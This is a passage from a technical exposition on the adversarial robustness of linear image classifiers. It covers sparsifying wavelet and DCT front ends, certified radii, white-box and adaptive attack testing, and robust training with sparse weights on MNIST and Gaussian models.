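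For weights of ±1, σ and μ are both 1, so dividing by N gives an average attenuation factor of at most min(KM/N, √(K/N)). With K = 16 and N = 784, this bound is 8.2% for the two-level Haar basis, which has M = 4. For the full-image DCT, M = 28 and KM/N is 57%, so the bound is √(K/N) = 14%. The bound is also 14% for the 8 × 8 block DCT, which has M = 8, because localised atoms improve on √(K/N) only if M is below √(N/K), which is 7 here.

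The 14% is not an artefact of a loose proof. For Gaussian weights, each entry of Pw is itself Gaussian with variance σ²Pₘₘ. The average white-box distortion divided by the average undefended distortion is therefore exactly

(√P₁₁ + … + √P_NN)/N

In the semi-white-box case, the corresponding ratio is the average of the Pₘₘ themselves, which is K/N. When the atoms are spread evenly over the image, every Pₘₘ is about K/N and the white-box ratio becomes √(K/N). If the retained atoms are single pixels, each Pₘₘ is 0 or 1 and the ratio falls to K/N. Sixteen separate 4 × 4 averages on 256 pixels give Pₘₘ = 1/16, which works out at 8.2%.

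If the front end retains all the 4 × 4 averages in a photograph, every Pₘₘ is at least 1/16. By this formula, the ratio is then at least 25%, even though K/N may be only 6%.

### Trained weights are not random

The theorems assume that w is independent of the data, but training makes w depend on it. A trained weight image is often smooth, as in the case of 3s against 7s. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, with the same sign throughout each 4 × 4 block. If an image's 16 retained atoms are the averages of 16 such blocks, then Pw equals w on those 256 pixels and zero elsewhere. Both attacks then cause 256/784 = 33% of the distortion they would cause without the defence. If each pixel had an independent random sign instead, the semi-white-box attack would cause 2% on average and the white-box attack 6%.

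If the weights are also zero outside those 16 blocks, w lies entirely in the retained subspace. Then Pw = w, and the front end removes none of the distortion. It can even make matters worse. In the eight-entry example, a classifier that uses only the first entry has w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and an undefended distortion of ε. But its projection is

Pw = (0.375, 0.375, −0.125, −0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125)

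which gives a white-box distortion of 1.5ε. The front end has made the first entry of its output depend on all eight entries of its input, so the attacker can use seven entries that the classifier previously ignored. For a given support, the largest attenuation factor that any w can have is the largest column sum of |Pₘₙ|, which here is 1.5.

Training tends to push w toward the subspace where the data lie. Each gradient step in logistic regression adds a multiple of one or more training images to w, and the weights of a linear SVM with the usual ℓ2 penalty are a weighted sum of training images. After the defender retrains on sparsified images, the weights are a combination of those images instead. If all the images had the same K atoms, Pw would equal w. Real images have different supports, so the front end may still remove the influence of atoms that matter for other images but not for the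 one under attack.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, make a similar point about neural networks. They object to explanations based on random weights because "trained networks are clearly not random". In their setting, the training data lie in a linear subspace and gradient descent trains the first layer of a two-layer network. Training changes only the part of each weight vector inside the subspace, so the perpendicular part keeps its random starting value. They prove that this perpendicular part can make the network vulnerable to small perturbations perpendicular to the subspace.

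The random-weight theorems describe such a leftover part better than they describe what the classifier learned. But a defender does not need a front end to remove it from a linear classifier, because starting from w = 0 prevents it and an ℓ2 penalty shrinks it. Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights or ℓ2 regularisation also made their networks more robust in those directions. Their assumption is only approximate for real images. In MNIST, 86 of the 784 principal components account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%.

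Retraining also makes the attenuation factor a poor basis for comparing two classifiers. A retrained classifier's weights may lie almost entirely in the retained subspace, so its factor is close to 1, but it may still be much more robust than the original. The defender should compare the original classifier's m/‖w‖₁ with the retrained one's m/‖Pw‖₁, using each classifier's own margin m and weights w.

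### Why a stable support does not secure the label

Even when the support is stable, the shifts in the K retained coefficients can add up to more than the margin.

A black 784-pixel image with 16 grey 4 × 4 blocks of brightness just over 0.2 has 16 non-zero coefficients of just over 0.8 in the two-level Haar basis. With M = 4 and ε = 0.1, these coefficients satisfy the SNR condition, which requires them to exceed 0.8, so no attack can change the support.

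If the classifier has independent Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, and b = 0, its score has a typical size of σ‖x‖₂ = 3.2σ. The undefended distortion averages 63σ, and the front end reduces the white-box distortion twelvefold, to 5.1σ. That is still larger than the typical score, so the attacker can flip the predicted label for about nine out of ten such classifiers.

Retaining more coefficients makes the problem worse. For K equal coefficients on separate atoms at the edge of the SNR condition, the average distortion is √K/2 times the average absolute score. A trained classifier should have larger margins than a random one, but the SNR condition contains no information about those margins.

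### A certificate for one input

The defender can combine the two requirements into a guarantee that does not assume anything about how training produced w. For an input x with true label y, let m = y(wᵀPx + b) be the margin after the front end has processed the clean input. If m is positive, no ℓ∞ attack can change the label as long as

ε < min(SNR limit, m/‖Pw‖₁)

If the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is below the SNR limit, the support stays the same and the score changes by (Pw)ᵀe. If the norm is also below m/‖Pw‖₁, that change is smaller than the margin m. The SNR limit is λ/(2M) for an exactly K-sparse input and (c_K − c_{K+1})/(2M) for a real image. The calculation takes one transform, one sort and one ℓ1 norm per image.

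If m/‖Pw‖₁ is smaller than the SNR limit, the certificate is exact apart from the limits on pixel values. If the SNR limit is smaller, some larger attacks may also leave the label unchanged, but the certificate does not cover them. The front end can even reduce the radius the defender can certify. In the eight-entry example, a classifier with w = x and b = 0 has a certified radius of 45/17 ≈ 2.65 without the front end. With it, the certified radius falls to the SNR limit of 0.53, even though projection changes neither the weights nor the margin.

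On real images, the gap will often be the main restriction. In the power-law example, it limited the budget to 0.0015, however large the margin. *Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning* (Gopalakrishnan, 2020) assumes the SNR condition for both theorems, but the condition held only approximately on MNIST, and a certificate requires it to hold exactly.

A defender can sometimes certify a label beyond the SNR limit by allowing for every support the attacker could produce. Each coefficient can shift by at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁, so the defender can sort the atoms into those the front end will certainly keep, those it will certainly discard, and those that could go either way. Call the set of certain atoms A, and let P_A project onto them. The signed score after any attack is then at least the sum of two parts:

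- The certain atoms and the constant contribute at least y(wᵀP_A x + b) − ε‖P_A w‖₁.
- Each uncertain atom, if the front end keeps it, contributes at least y(ψⱼᵀw)(ψⱼᵀx) − ε|ψⱼᵀw|‖ψⱼ‖₁. The front end keeps exactly K − |A| of them, where |A| is the number of certain atoms, so the defender adds the K − |A| lowest of these values.

If the total is positive, no attack within the budget can change the label. This works for the near-tie in the previous section, x = 6ψ₁ + 3ψ₃ + 2.9ψ₄, where an attack with ε = 0.03 could replace ψ₃ with ψ₄. ψ₁ is certain and, with the same w as before, contributes at least 4.24 − 0.06 = 4.18. The front end also keeps either ψ₃, which contributes at least −3.06, or ψ₄, which contributes 0 because ψ₄ᵀw = 0. The signed score is therefore at least 1.12, so the attack cannot change the label even though it can change the support. The bound becomes loose when many atoms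 are uncertain, because it may add the lowest contributions of atoms that no single attack could bring in together.

For a biorthogonal wavelet, P is no longer symmetric, so the defender must replace Pw with Pᵀw in the distortion and in m/‖Pw‖₁. The strongest attack within the SNR limit becomes ε·sgn(Pᵀw).

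## Testing the front end against an attacker who knows it

In both published tests of the front end on a linear classifier, a linear SVM has to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, and the front end keeps 2% of the wavelet coefficients, or about 16 of 784. Marzi and colleagues ran the first test, training on three quarters of the images and testing on the rest. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues ran the follow-up with a different wavelet and a smaller budget. In both tests, the attacker is assumed to know the true label, so every perturbation pushes the score toward the wrong class.

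| | First test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel range | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Budget ε as published | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Budget on the 0-to-1 scale | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| No front end, no attack | 98.20% | 98.64% |
| No front end, attacked | 0% | 0.25% |
| Front end, no attack | 98.59% | – |
| Front end, semi-white-box attack | 97.31% | 98.37% |
| Front end, white-box attack | 94.62% | 95.37% |

The first test's published attack budget is two and a half times the follow-up's, but only a quarter larger when both are put on the same scale. In the first test, the white-box attack lowers the defended classifier's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, about three times as much as the semi-white-box attack does.

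Some of the smaller differences in the table may be chance. MNIST contains about 14,400 images of 3s and 7s, so a quarter of them gives at most 3,600 test images. With that many images, the front end's apparent gain in clean accuracy (98.20% to 98.59%) is 14 images, and the gap between the two white-box results is 27. The large effect, from near 0% to about 95%, is clearly real for the attacks that the researchers tried, but a better attack might bring the 95% down.

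### When the white-box formula is not the strongest attack

The white-box attack in the table perturbs the image by ε·sgn(Pw), directed against the true label. P is the projection for the clean image, so the attack is guaranteed to be optimal only if the support cannot change. Few real digits are likely to meet the SNR condition that ensures this at budgets near 0.1, so for most test images the attack is not proven to be the worst case.

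The formula can fail when the attack changes the support, because the front end then projects onto different atoms and discards part of a perturbation designed for the original ones. Both papers show signs of this. The white-box attack did less damage than the semi-white-box attack at larger K and, in the follow-up, also at larger ε. An optimal white-box attack could not do worse, since an attacker who knows the front end can always ignore it. Marzi and colleagues explain that the attack was aimed at the "wrong subspace", and set the problem aside because a front end with a large K removes too little of the perturbation to be useful.

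The formula can also miss a different perturbation that does more damage by swapping atoms. This failure leaves no trace in a plot of accuracy, and it can happen at any K. For example, take the eight-entry Haar basis with K = 2, the same weights as before, w = (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1), a constant b = −2, and the input

x = 6ψ₁ + 2.9ψ₃ + 3ψ₄

The front end keeps ψ₁ and ψ₄, which contribute 2.24 and 0 to the score. The total is therefore 2.24, and the classifier correctly predicts +1. Every entry of Pw is 0.25, so the white-box attack lowers all eight entries of the input by ε and reduces the score by 2ε. At ε = 0.03 the score is still 2.18, and this attack flips the label only when ε reaches about 1.1.

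A better attack makes the front end keep ψ₃, which has a weight coefficient of −1, instead of ψ₄. The perturbation 0.03 × (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1) raises the coefficient on ψ₃ to 2.96 and lowers the one on ψ₄ to 2.94. The score falls to 4.24 − 2.96 − 2 = −0.72, and the label flips. The smallest budget that allows this swap is 0.025, so a tester who relied on the formula would overestimate the safe budget by a factor of more than 40.

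### Iterated projection and support overlap

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues improve the attack by recomputing the support. They start from the semi-white-box perturbation, find the atoms that the front end keeps for the attacked image, project w onto those atoms, and use the signs of the result as the next perturbation:

e_new = ε·sgn(P(x + e_old)w)

Here P(x + e_old) is the projection for the attacked image. If the true label is +1, the attacker reverses the sign. Repeating this step makes the perturbation and the support consistent with each other. In the paper's plots, the iterated attack does more damage than the one-step formula where the support is unstable.

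However, the iteration finds the best perturbation only for a support it has already reached. In the eight-entry example with ε = 0.03, the semi-white-box perturbation raises the coefficient on ψ₃ by 0.03 and doesn't change the one on ψ₄, so the front end still keeps ψ₄. The next step is therefore the original white-box attack, and all later steps repeat it. The iteration finds the swap only when ε exceeds 0.1, four times the budget the swap needs.

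The front end keeps K atoms for each image, and histograms in the follow-up's appendix show how many of the atoms kept for the clean image are also kept for the attacked one. The overlap is high for most images. Where it is low, the output image can look badly distorted, though the classifier often still gets it right. The histograms look almost the same for images where the defence fails and images where it succeeds.

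This suggests that changes of support did not cause most of the recorded failures. More likely, the shifts in the retained coefficients added up to more than the margin. But the attacks that produced these histograms did not search for damaging swaps, so a high overlap is weak evidence of how many swaps were available. The count also treats all atoms alike, even though swapping one atom with a large weight coefficient can matter more than swapping five others.

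### Adaptive attacks and misleading gradients

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input entry. For a linear classifier with a sparsifying front end, the gradient is Pw while the support stays the same. When a swap changes the support, the score jumps, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. An attack that follows gradients can therefore miss a successful perturbation nearby.

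Misleading gradients have made many defences look stronger than they were. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, uses an operation very similar to the front end's. In each layer of a neural network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. Its designers tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with ε = 8/255. They reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network and 50.0% for one also trained on attacked images.

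Tramèr and colleagues plotted the difference between class scores along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. At each step of their attack, they averaged the gradients from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to find a direction that held over a wider region. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% and 0.16%.

That result doesn't transfer directly to the sparsifying front end, which selects coefficients once instead of in every layer and so produces far fewer jumps. A tester should still try something similar, but for a linear classifier, averaging Pw over perturbed copies is not enough, because each copy's gradient leaves out the jumps. The tester can include them by estimating the slope from differences between the copies' scores.

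Another common technique replaces a troublesome step with a simple substitute when calculating the gradient, usually the identity, which returns its input unchanged. With a linear classifier, substituting the identity makes the gradient w, which gives the semi-white-box attack. A report that a defence of this kind "resists gradient approximation" may therefore mean only that it resists an attacker who ignores the front end.

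The tester also has to attack the preprocessing and the classifier as one system. Bafna and colleagues calculated their attacks against a classifier alone and then ran the attacked images through their defence, which, like the front end, keeps the largest coefficients. When Tramèr and colleagues calculated the attack through both stages, they could fool the defended network by changing about as few pixels as it takes to fool an undefended one.

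Running the attack with a very large budget helps check whether it works. With pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat chance. If accuracy on two classes stays well above 50% at this budget, the attack is failing. Tramèr and colleagues treated another defence's accuracy of nearly 40% on ten classes at ε = 0.5 as a sign that the attack was failing, and traced the problem to numerically unstable calculations.

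### Searching for swaps, and calculating the exact worst case

For the linear system, a tester can search for damaging swaps directly. Suppose the attacker wants the front end to keep a particular set S of K atoms, with particular signs for their coefficients. The score is then a linear function of the perturbation e. Every coefficient in S must be at least as large in magnitude as every coefficient outside it, and e must respect the budget and the limits on pixel values. These constraints can all be written as linear inequalities, so finding the most damaging e for this S and these signs is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

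A good search would start with sets that differ from the clean support by one or two swaps between nearly tied entries, choose the swaps that move the score furthest toward the wrong class, and solve the linear program for each. The eight-entry example has only one near-tie, and solving the first program yields the attack.

The exact worst case is the worst result over all possible sets and signs. There are about 10³³ ways to choose 16 atoms from 784, too many to check one by one. But the tester can exclude every set that the budget cannot produce, and a mixed-integer program can search the rest without listing them all. The program has a threshold τ and a yes-or-no variable for each atom that the front end might or might not keep. Atoms marked "yes" must have coefficients of magnitude at least τ, those marked "no" at most τ, and exactly K atoms must be marked "yes". Further yes-or-no variables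 handle coefficients that could change sign.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues mention exact solvers of this type for neural networks and note that their running time can grow exponentially with network size. A linear classifier with a front end has just one nonlinear step, so it should be easier, but hundreds of undecided atoms could still make the calculation too slow. Even then, a solver that stops early usually returns both the best attack it found and a limit on how much worse any attack could be. Neither paper reports such a calculation for the linear SVM. Running one on a few hundred digits would show how far the 94.62% and 95.37% are from the true robust accuracy.

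### Why better recovery cannot help

A simple argument shows that no method can estimate the clean image well enough to remove an ℓ∞ attack altogether when the basis has a constant atom, as the full-image DCT does. This includes methods more sophisticated than keeping the K largest coefficients.

Every entry of the constant atom is 1/√N. Adding ε to every pixel changes only this atom's coefficient, by ε√N, so the perturbation is 1-sparse. Its Euclidean length, ε√N, is the largest that an ℓ∞ attack allows.

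With ε = 0.1, an attacker can turn a uniformly grey image at 0.4 or one at 0.6 into the same uniform grey of 0.5. Any recovery method must then give the same answer for both. The originals are a distance of 2ε√N apart, so that answer is at least ε√N away from one of them. The same construction works for any sparse image that includes the constant atom and leaves enough room in the pixel range.

For a 784-pixel image with ε = 0.1, the limit is 2.8, about 30% of the typical length of an MNIST digit as a vector. The attacked image is never more than ε√N from the original, so a defender who does nothing already achieves this limit, and in the worst case no recovery method improves on leaving the image alone.

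Localised atoms lower the limit, though not by much at this size. For example, in the two-level Haar basis, two images can each have 16 blocks of brightness 0.2 on a black background, with no blocks in common. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can turn both into the same image of 32 blocks at brightness 0.1. The originals are 4.5 apart, so the recovery error is at least 2.3 for one of them.

Published recovery theorems are consistent with this limit. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, analyse basis pursuit, which finds the coefficients with the smallest ℓ1 norm that reproduce the observed image to within a Euclidean distance η. They prove that the error is at most 6η if the clean image is exactly K-sparse and the perturbation is no longer than η. To cover every ℓ∞ attack, the defender has to set η = ε√N. The error bound is then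 6ε√N, or 16.8 in the example above, which is larger than the error of about 9.4 that would result from returning a black image for a typical digit.

For ℓ∞ attacks, Dhaliwal and Hambrook use the Dantzig selector, which limits each coefficient of the difference between the observed and reconstructed images. Their error bound is 6√K·η₂, where η₂ is the largest coefficient that the perturbation can have. In a basis with a constant atom, η₂ can reach ε√N, which makes the bound 67 for K = 16. In the two-level Haar basis, η₂ is at most Mε = 0.4, and the bound falls to 9.6. They also add a constraint that keeps every reconstructed pixel within 2ε of the original. This limits the total error to 2ε√N, which is still twice the bound with no defence.

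Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, derive another basis pursuit bound with a term proportional to √N times the budget ε. Their budget limits each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation instead of each pixel, so their ε is not directly comparable with a per-pixel ε. The √N arises for the same reason, because N changes of size ε have a combined Euclidean length of ε√N.

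A sparsifying front end can still help, because the classifier doesn't need an accurate image. Adding ε to every pixel changes an undefended classifier's score by ε times the sum of the weights. For 784 weights of +1 or −1 with random signs, the change at ε = 0.1 is typically about 2.8, compared with 78.4 for the strongest attack, so the perturbation that makes recovery impossible is nearly harmless to this classifier. Any benefit from the front end must come from reducing the distortion of the score, as in the attenuation theorems. Margins and accuracy under attack are therefore much better measures of the front end than how well it reconstructs the image.

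### What the experiments leave out

The most important omission in both papers is a comparison with a linear classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The designers could have trained one without any front end. An ordinary SVM whose accuracy drops to 0% is easy to beat, so the results don't show that sparsifying the input is better than choosing the weights more carefully.

The tests also combine two changes, adding a front end and retraining the SVM on sparsified images. Retraining alone may have made the weights less vulnerable. A tester could separate the effects by attacking the retrained SVM with the front end removed. The papers also don't compare the front end with rounding each pixel to black or white.

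The attack formulas in both papers do not account for the limited range of pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are at one end of that range and can move in only one direction, so an attacker who has to produce a valid image could not make many of the planned changes. This may make both the undefended and the defended classifiers look weaker than they are. Stronger attacks that change the support may also exist, and leaving them out would make only the defended classifier look stronger than it is.

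The later paper *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) uses a different front end, which keeps the largest coefficients of small image patches and rounds each to +1 or −1, so a perturbation cannot get through merely by changing the size of a retained coefficient. An attacker then has to change which coefficients the front end keeps, or their signs, which makes it even more important to search for damaging swaps. The paper tests neural networks on CIFAR-10, so its results do not establish how the original linear system would perform.

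The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked do not include the original front end. It is unclear whether anyone outside the original group has repeated the linear test with a stronger attack. Until someone does, 94.62% and 95.37% are best read as upper bounds on robust accuracy under the papers' own attack rules.

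## Making the classifier's weights sparse instead

Neither front-end paper compares its defence with a linear classifier that has no front end and is trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Such training keeps the distortion ε‖w‖₁ small relative to the margins and tends to set many weights to zero.

### The worst-case hinge loss

An SVM minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), added up over the training images. Since a lower margin m never reduces this loss, and an ℓ∞ attack can lower m by up to ε‖w‖₁, the worst-case loss is

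max(0, 1 − y(wᵀx + b) + ε‖w‖₁)

Robust training minimises the sum of this quantity over the training examples. For a linear classifier the formula is exact, whereas with a neural network each training step requires a search for a strong attack, which may miss the strongest one. The formula is also convex in w and b, so standard software can find the best weights by solving a linear program.

The formula adapts to a limited pixel range. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker can lower pixel i by at most min(ε, xᵢ) and raise it by at most min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). Replacing ε|wᵢ| with |wᵢ| times the limit in the harmful direction gives the exact worst case, and the problem stays convex.

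To see why many weights end up at zero, suppose pixel i has zero weight and the trainer raises that weight slightly, to t. The term ε‖w‖₁ grows by εt for every image, while each margin changes by t·yxᵢ. The total loss falls only if yxᵢ averages more than ε over the images whose worst-case loss is above zero. At the optimum, b balances the two classes among these images, so this average is half the difference between the pixel's two class means. A pixel therefore gets no weight unless its average brightness among these images differs by at least 2ε between the classes.

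If the classes are equally common and no pixel's mean over the whole training set differs between classes by more than 2ε, setting every weight to zero is optimal. The earlier bound on a linear classifier's average ℓ∞ radius also depends on the largest of these differences between class means.

### How this differs from an ℓ1 penalty

An ℓ1-regularised SVM minimises c‖w‖₁ plus the sum of the ordinary hinge losses. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that this is also a form of robust training, but against a different attacker, who has one total budget c to share among all the training images. The result requires that no linear classifier gets every training image right. Moving one image by α raises its loss by at most α‖w‖₁, so the total increase is at most c‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches this maximum by spending the whole budget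 on a single misclassified image.

Four images show the difference. Suppose ‖w‖₁ = 5 and ε = 0.2, so an attack can lower each margin by 1.

| Margin | Clean hinge loss | Worst-case hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Total | 1.7 | 4.2 |

An ℓ1 penalty with c = 0.2 gives a total of 2.7, which is too low because it counts the attack on only one image. Setting c to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 gives 5.7, which is too high because it adds the full amount even for the image with a margin of 3.

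Separate budgets for each image are the right model here, because an attacker who perturbs each test image separately hits every one in the worst direction. Xu and colleagues call such budgets "overly conservative", which is a fair criticism when the disturbance is random noise, since noise rarely hits every image in the worst direction.

For the hinge loss without pixel limits, the two methods produce the same family of classifiers. With s = 1 + ε‖w‖₁, the worst-case loss max(0, s − m) equals s·max(0, 1 − m/s), which is s times the ordinary hinge loss of a classifier with w and b divided by s. Dividing by s changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii. After this rescaling, the optimality conditions match those of an ℓ1-regularised SVM with c = εn, where n is the number of training images with positive worst-case loss (images exactly at the corner of the loss count as fractions).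 For example, if 1,000 images have positive worst-case loss and ε = 0.1, c is 100.

A defender can therefore use ordinary ℓ1-SVM software, try a range of values for c, and keep the classifier for which the most validation images satisfy m > ε‖w‖₁. The equivalence fails for the logistic loss, which has no corner beyond which an image stops contributing to the loss.

The usual SVM instead penalises the ℓ2 norm of the weights. By the same theorem, this protects against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. It protects much less against ℓ∞ attacks, because ‖w‖₁ can be up to √N times ‖w‖₂.

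### The best weights for two Gaussian classes

A simple model shows exactly which weights a defender should drop. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the inputs are Gaussian, with mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. The entries are independent and have variance 1. For a linear classifier with b = 0, the margin then has mean wᵀμ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. An attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, so the robust error (the error rate under the strongest attack) is

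Q((wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂)

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The defender wants the fraction to be as large as possible. If every weight has the same sign as its mean, the numerator is the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). An entry with |μᵢ| below ε can only reduce this sum, so its weight should be zero. For the other entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best weights are proportional to |μᵢ| − ε. The solution is

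wᵢ = sgn(μᵢ)·max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

This operation, soft-thresholding, moves every mean toward zero by ε and stops at zero. The resulting robust error is Q(‖w‖₂).

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that no classifier can do better in this model. An attacker can subtract a fixed vector z from every input in class +1 and add it to every input in class −1, where zᵢ is μᵢ clipped to the range from −ε to ε. This moves the class means to ±w, because μ − z is the soft-thresholded mean w. The best classifier for two Gaussian classes with means ±w has error Q(‖w‖₂), which the linear rule already achieves. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) also derives soft-thresholded means for ℓ∞ attacks.

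### One strong entry and ninety-nine weak ones

In this example, the first entry has a mean of 1, the other ninety-nine have a mean of 0.15, and ε = 0.2. Without an attacker, the best weights equal the means. The ninety-nine weak entries together then separate the classes with an error of 6.8%, compared with 15.9% for the strong entry alone. But the attacker can shift each weak entry by 0.2, which is more than its mean. The table shows what happens as the defender reduces the weak entries' weights while keeping a weight of 1 on the strong entry.

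| Weight on each weak entry | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.6% | 48.7% |
| 0.05 | 5.9% | 31.0% |
| 0.02 | 10.2% | 24.6% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 21.2% |

The dense classifier is about as accurate as random guessing under attack. Dropping the weak entries more than halves its robust error but quadruples its clean error. The two middle rows show the best rules for smaller budgets of about 0.105 and 0.133.

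The choice of ε in training therefore matters. If the attacker's real budget is 0.1, the fully sparse rule has a robust error of 18.4%, slightly worse than the dense rule's 18.0%. The rule trained with ε = 0.1 has a robust error of 15.2%.

In practice the defender has to estimate the means. With 100 labelled examples, each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, so the estimates for about 31 of the ninety-nine weak entries will exceed the threshold of 0.2 by chance. The thresholded rule then has a robust error of roughly 28% instead of 21.2%. Bhagoji and colleagues also study learning from limited examples, with a Gaussian prior on μ. The best learner in their analysis thresholds the posterior mean, which is closer to zero than the raw average.

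The trade-off between clean and robust error depends on the attack. For an ℓ2 attack on the same two classes, the weights w = μ are optimal at every budget, so robustness costs no clean accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues show that this changes when one class is rarer. The best boundary then lies at a distance

ln(π₋/π₊)/(2(‖μ‖₂ − ε))

from the midpoint, toward the rarer class, where π₊ and π₋ are the class proportions and class +1 is the rarer one. With ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and an 80:20 split, the boundary is at 0.69 without an attacker and at 1.39 for ε = 0.5. The robust rule therefore assigns even the average member of the rare class to the common one. A defender who reports only overall robust accuracy would not notice this.

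The protection from sparse weights is also limited to attacks that change each entry by a limited amount. In *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021) point out that any linear classifier in this model has a robust error of 50% once an attacker may overwrite a single entry without limit.

### Limits on any classifier for real images

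Bhagoji and colleagues also give a lower bound on robust error that needs no model of the data, so it applies to real digits, which are not Gaussian. If a 3 and a 7 differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The bound comes from pairing as many such 3s and 7s as possible, using each image at most once. With 2,000 images per class and 200 pairs, for example, every classifier must misclassify at least 200 of the 4,000 images under attack, an error of 5%. Finding the pairs is an optimal transport problem, in which the cost of pairing two images is 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise. The bound is tight, meaning that some classifier achieves it on those images.

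For 2,000 MNIST 3s and 2,000 7s, the ℓ∞ bound on error was almost always zero for budgets below 0.5. It jumped to 50% at 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same grey. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that the accuracies of about 95% in the front-end tests, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.125, are near a ceiling. It also doesn't show that a practical classifier can do better, because a classifier that memorised the 4,000 images could achieve the bound, and a larger sample might contain closer pairs.

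For ℓ2 attacks, the same researchers compared the bound with the robust error of a convolutional network with 99.9% clean accuracy on this pair of digits. The network's robust error was above the bound, and robust training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds from optimal transport, including some that use the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

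It is unclear whether anyone has published the accuracy of a robustly trained linear classifier on 3s and 7s under ℓ∞ attack. Measuring it would require solving one convex problem for each value of c and counting the test images with m > ε‖w‖₁. The result would be exact under the attack rules of the front-end papers. The front end's 95.37% at ε = 0.1 is only an upper bound, so a higher score on the same test images would show that the robustly trained classifier is more accurate, but a lower score would not show which is better.

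### When a front end can beat sparse weights

In the Gaussian model, a front end cannot help because the optimality proof covers every classifier, including nonlinear ones. The model also suits a front end poorly because its inputs are not sparse, and the largest of a hundred noisy entries is usually the largest because of noise.

The situation changes when the informative entries differ between inputs. Suppose each input has 100 entries, all zero except one, which is 1 and sits at a random position. The label is +1 if the 1 is among the first fifty entries and −1 otherwise. A front end that keeps only the largest entry (K = 1) finds the right position for any ε below 0.5. If the classifier then uses weights of +1 on the first half and −1 on the second, with b = 0, every input has a certified radius of 0.5.

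At ε = 0.1, no linear classifier has robust accuracy above 54%, compared with 100% for the front end. Suppose a linear classifier is robustly correct for a 1 at position i in the first half and for a 1 at position j in the second. Then wᵢ + b > 0.1‖w‖₁ and wⱼ + b < −0.1‖w‖₁, so wᵢ − wⱼ > 0.2‖w‖₁. If it were robustly correct for five positions in each half, these would form five pairs with no shared positions, and the differences would add up to more than ‖w‖₁, which is impossible. It can therefore be robustly correct for at most four positions in one of the halves, which gives the 54% bound.

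The advantage comes from choosing the support separately for each input, whereas sparse weights ignore the same entries every time. Handwritten strokes shift from one digit to the next, so the front end may have some of this advantage on MNIST. But the average brightness of 3s and 7s also differs strongly in some regions, which sparse weights can use.

A defender can also combine the two methods. If P is the projection onto the atoms that the front end keeps for a training image x, the worst-case loss with the front end in place is

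max(0, 1 − y(wᵀPx + b) + ε‖Pw‖₁)

as long as the attack cannot change the support. P depends on the image but not on w, so the sum over the training set is still convex. For images whose support can change, the formula is only an approximation. Training this way would reduce ‖Pw‖₁ directly, which retraining on sparsified images does only by accident.

### Robust regression and sparse principal components

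Recent work applies the same mathematics to problems other than classification. In linear regression with coefficients β, an ℓ∞ attack with budget δ raises the squared error on an example from r² to (|r| + δ‖β‖₁)², where r is the prediction error. The lasso, the standard method for sparse regression, adds λ‖β‖₁ outside the square instead. Expanding the robust version gives

r² + 2δ|r|·‖β‖₁ + δ²‖β‖₁²

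The middle term is an ℓ1 penalty that grows with the prediction error, so noisier data automatically receive a stronger penalty. This helps explain why a good value of δ, unlike a good λ for the lasso, does not depend on the noise level. Ribeiro, Zachariah, Bach and Schön published this result in 2023, and *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) builds on it.

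The same work shows that when there are more coefficients than examples and the examples are linearly independent, a small enough δ gives the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm among those that fit the training data exactly. It also shows that when δ is above a second threshold, the best coefficients are all zero. For labels of ±1 and equally common classes, this threshold is half the largest difference between the class means, the same as for the hinge loss.

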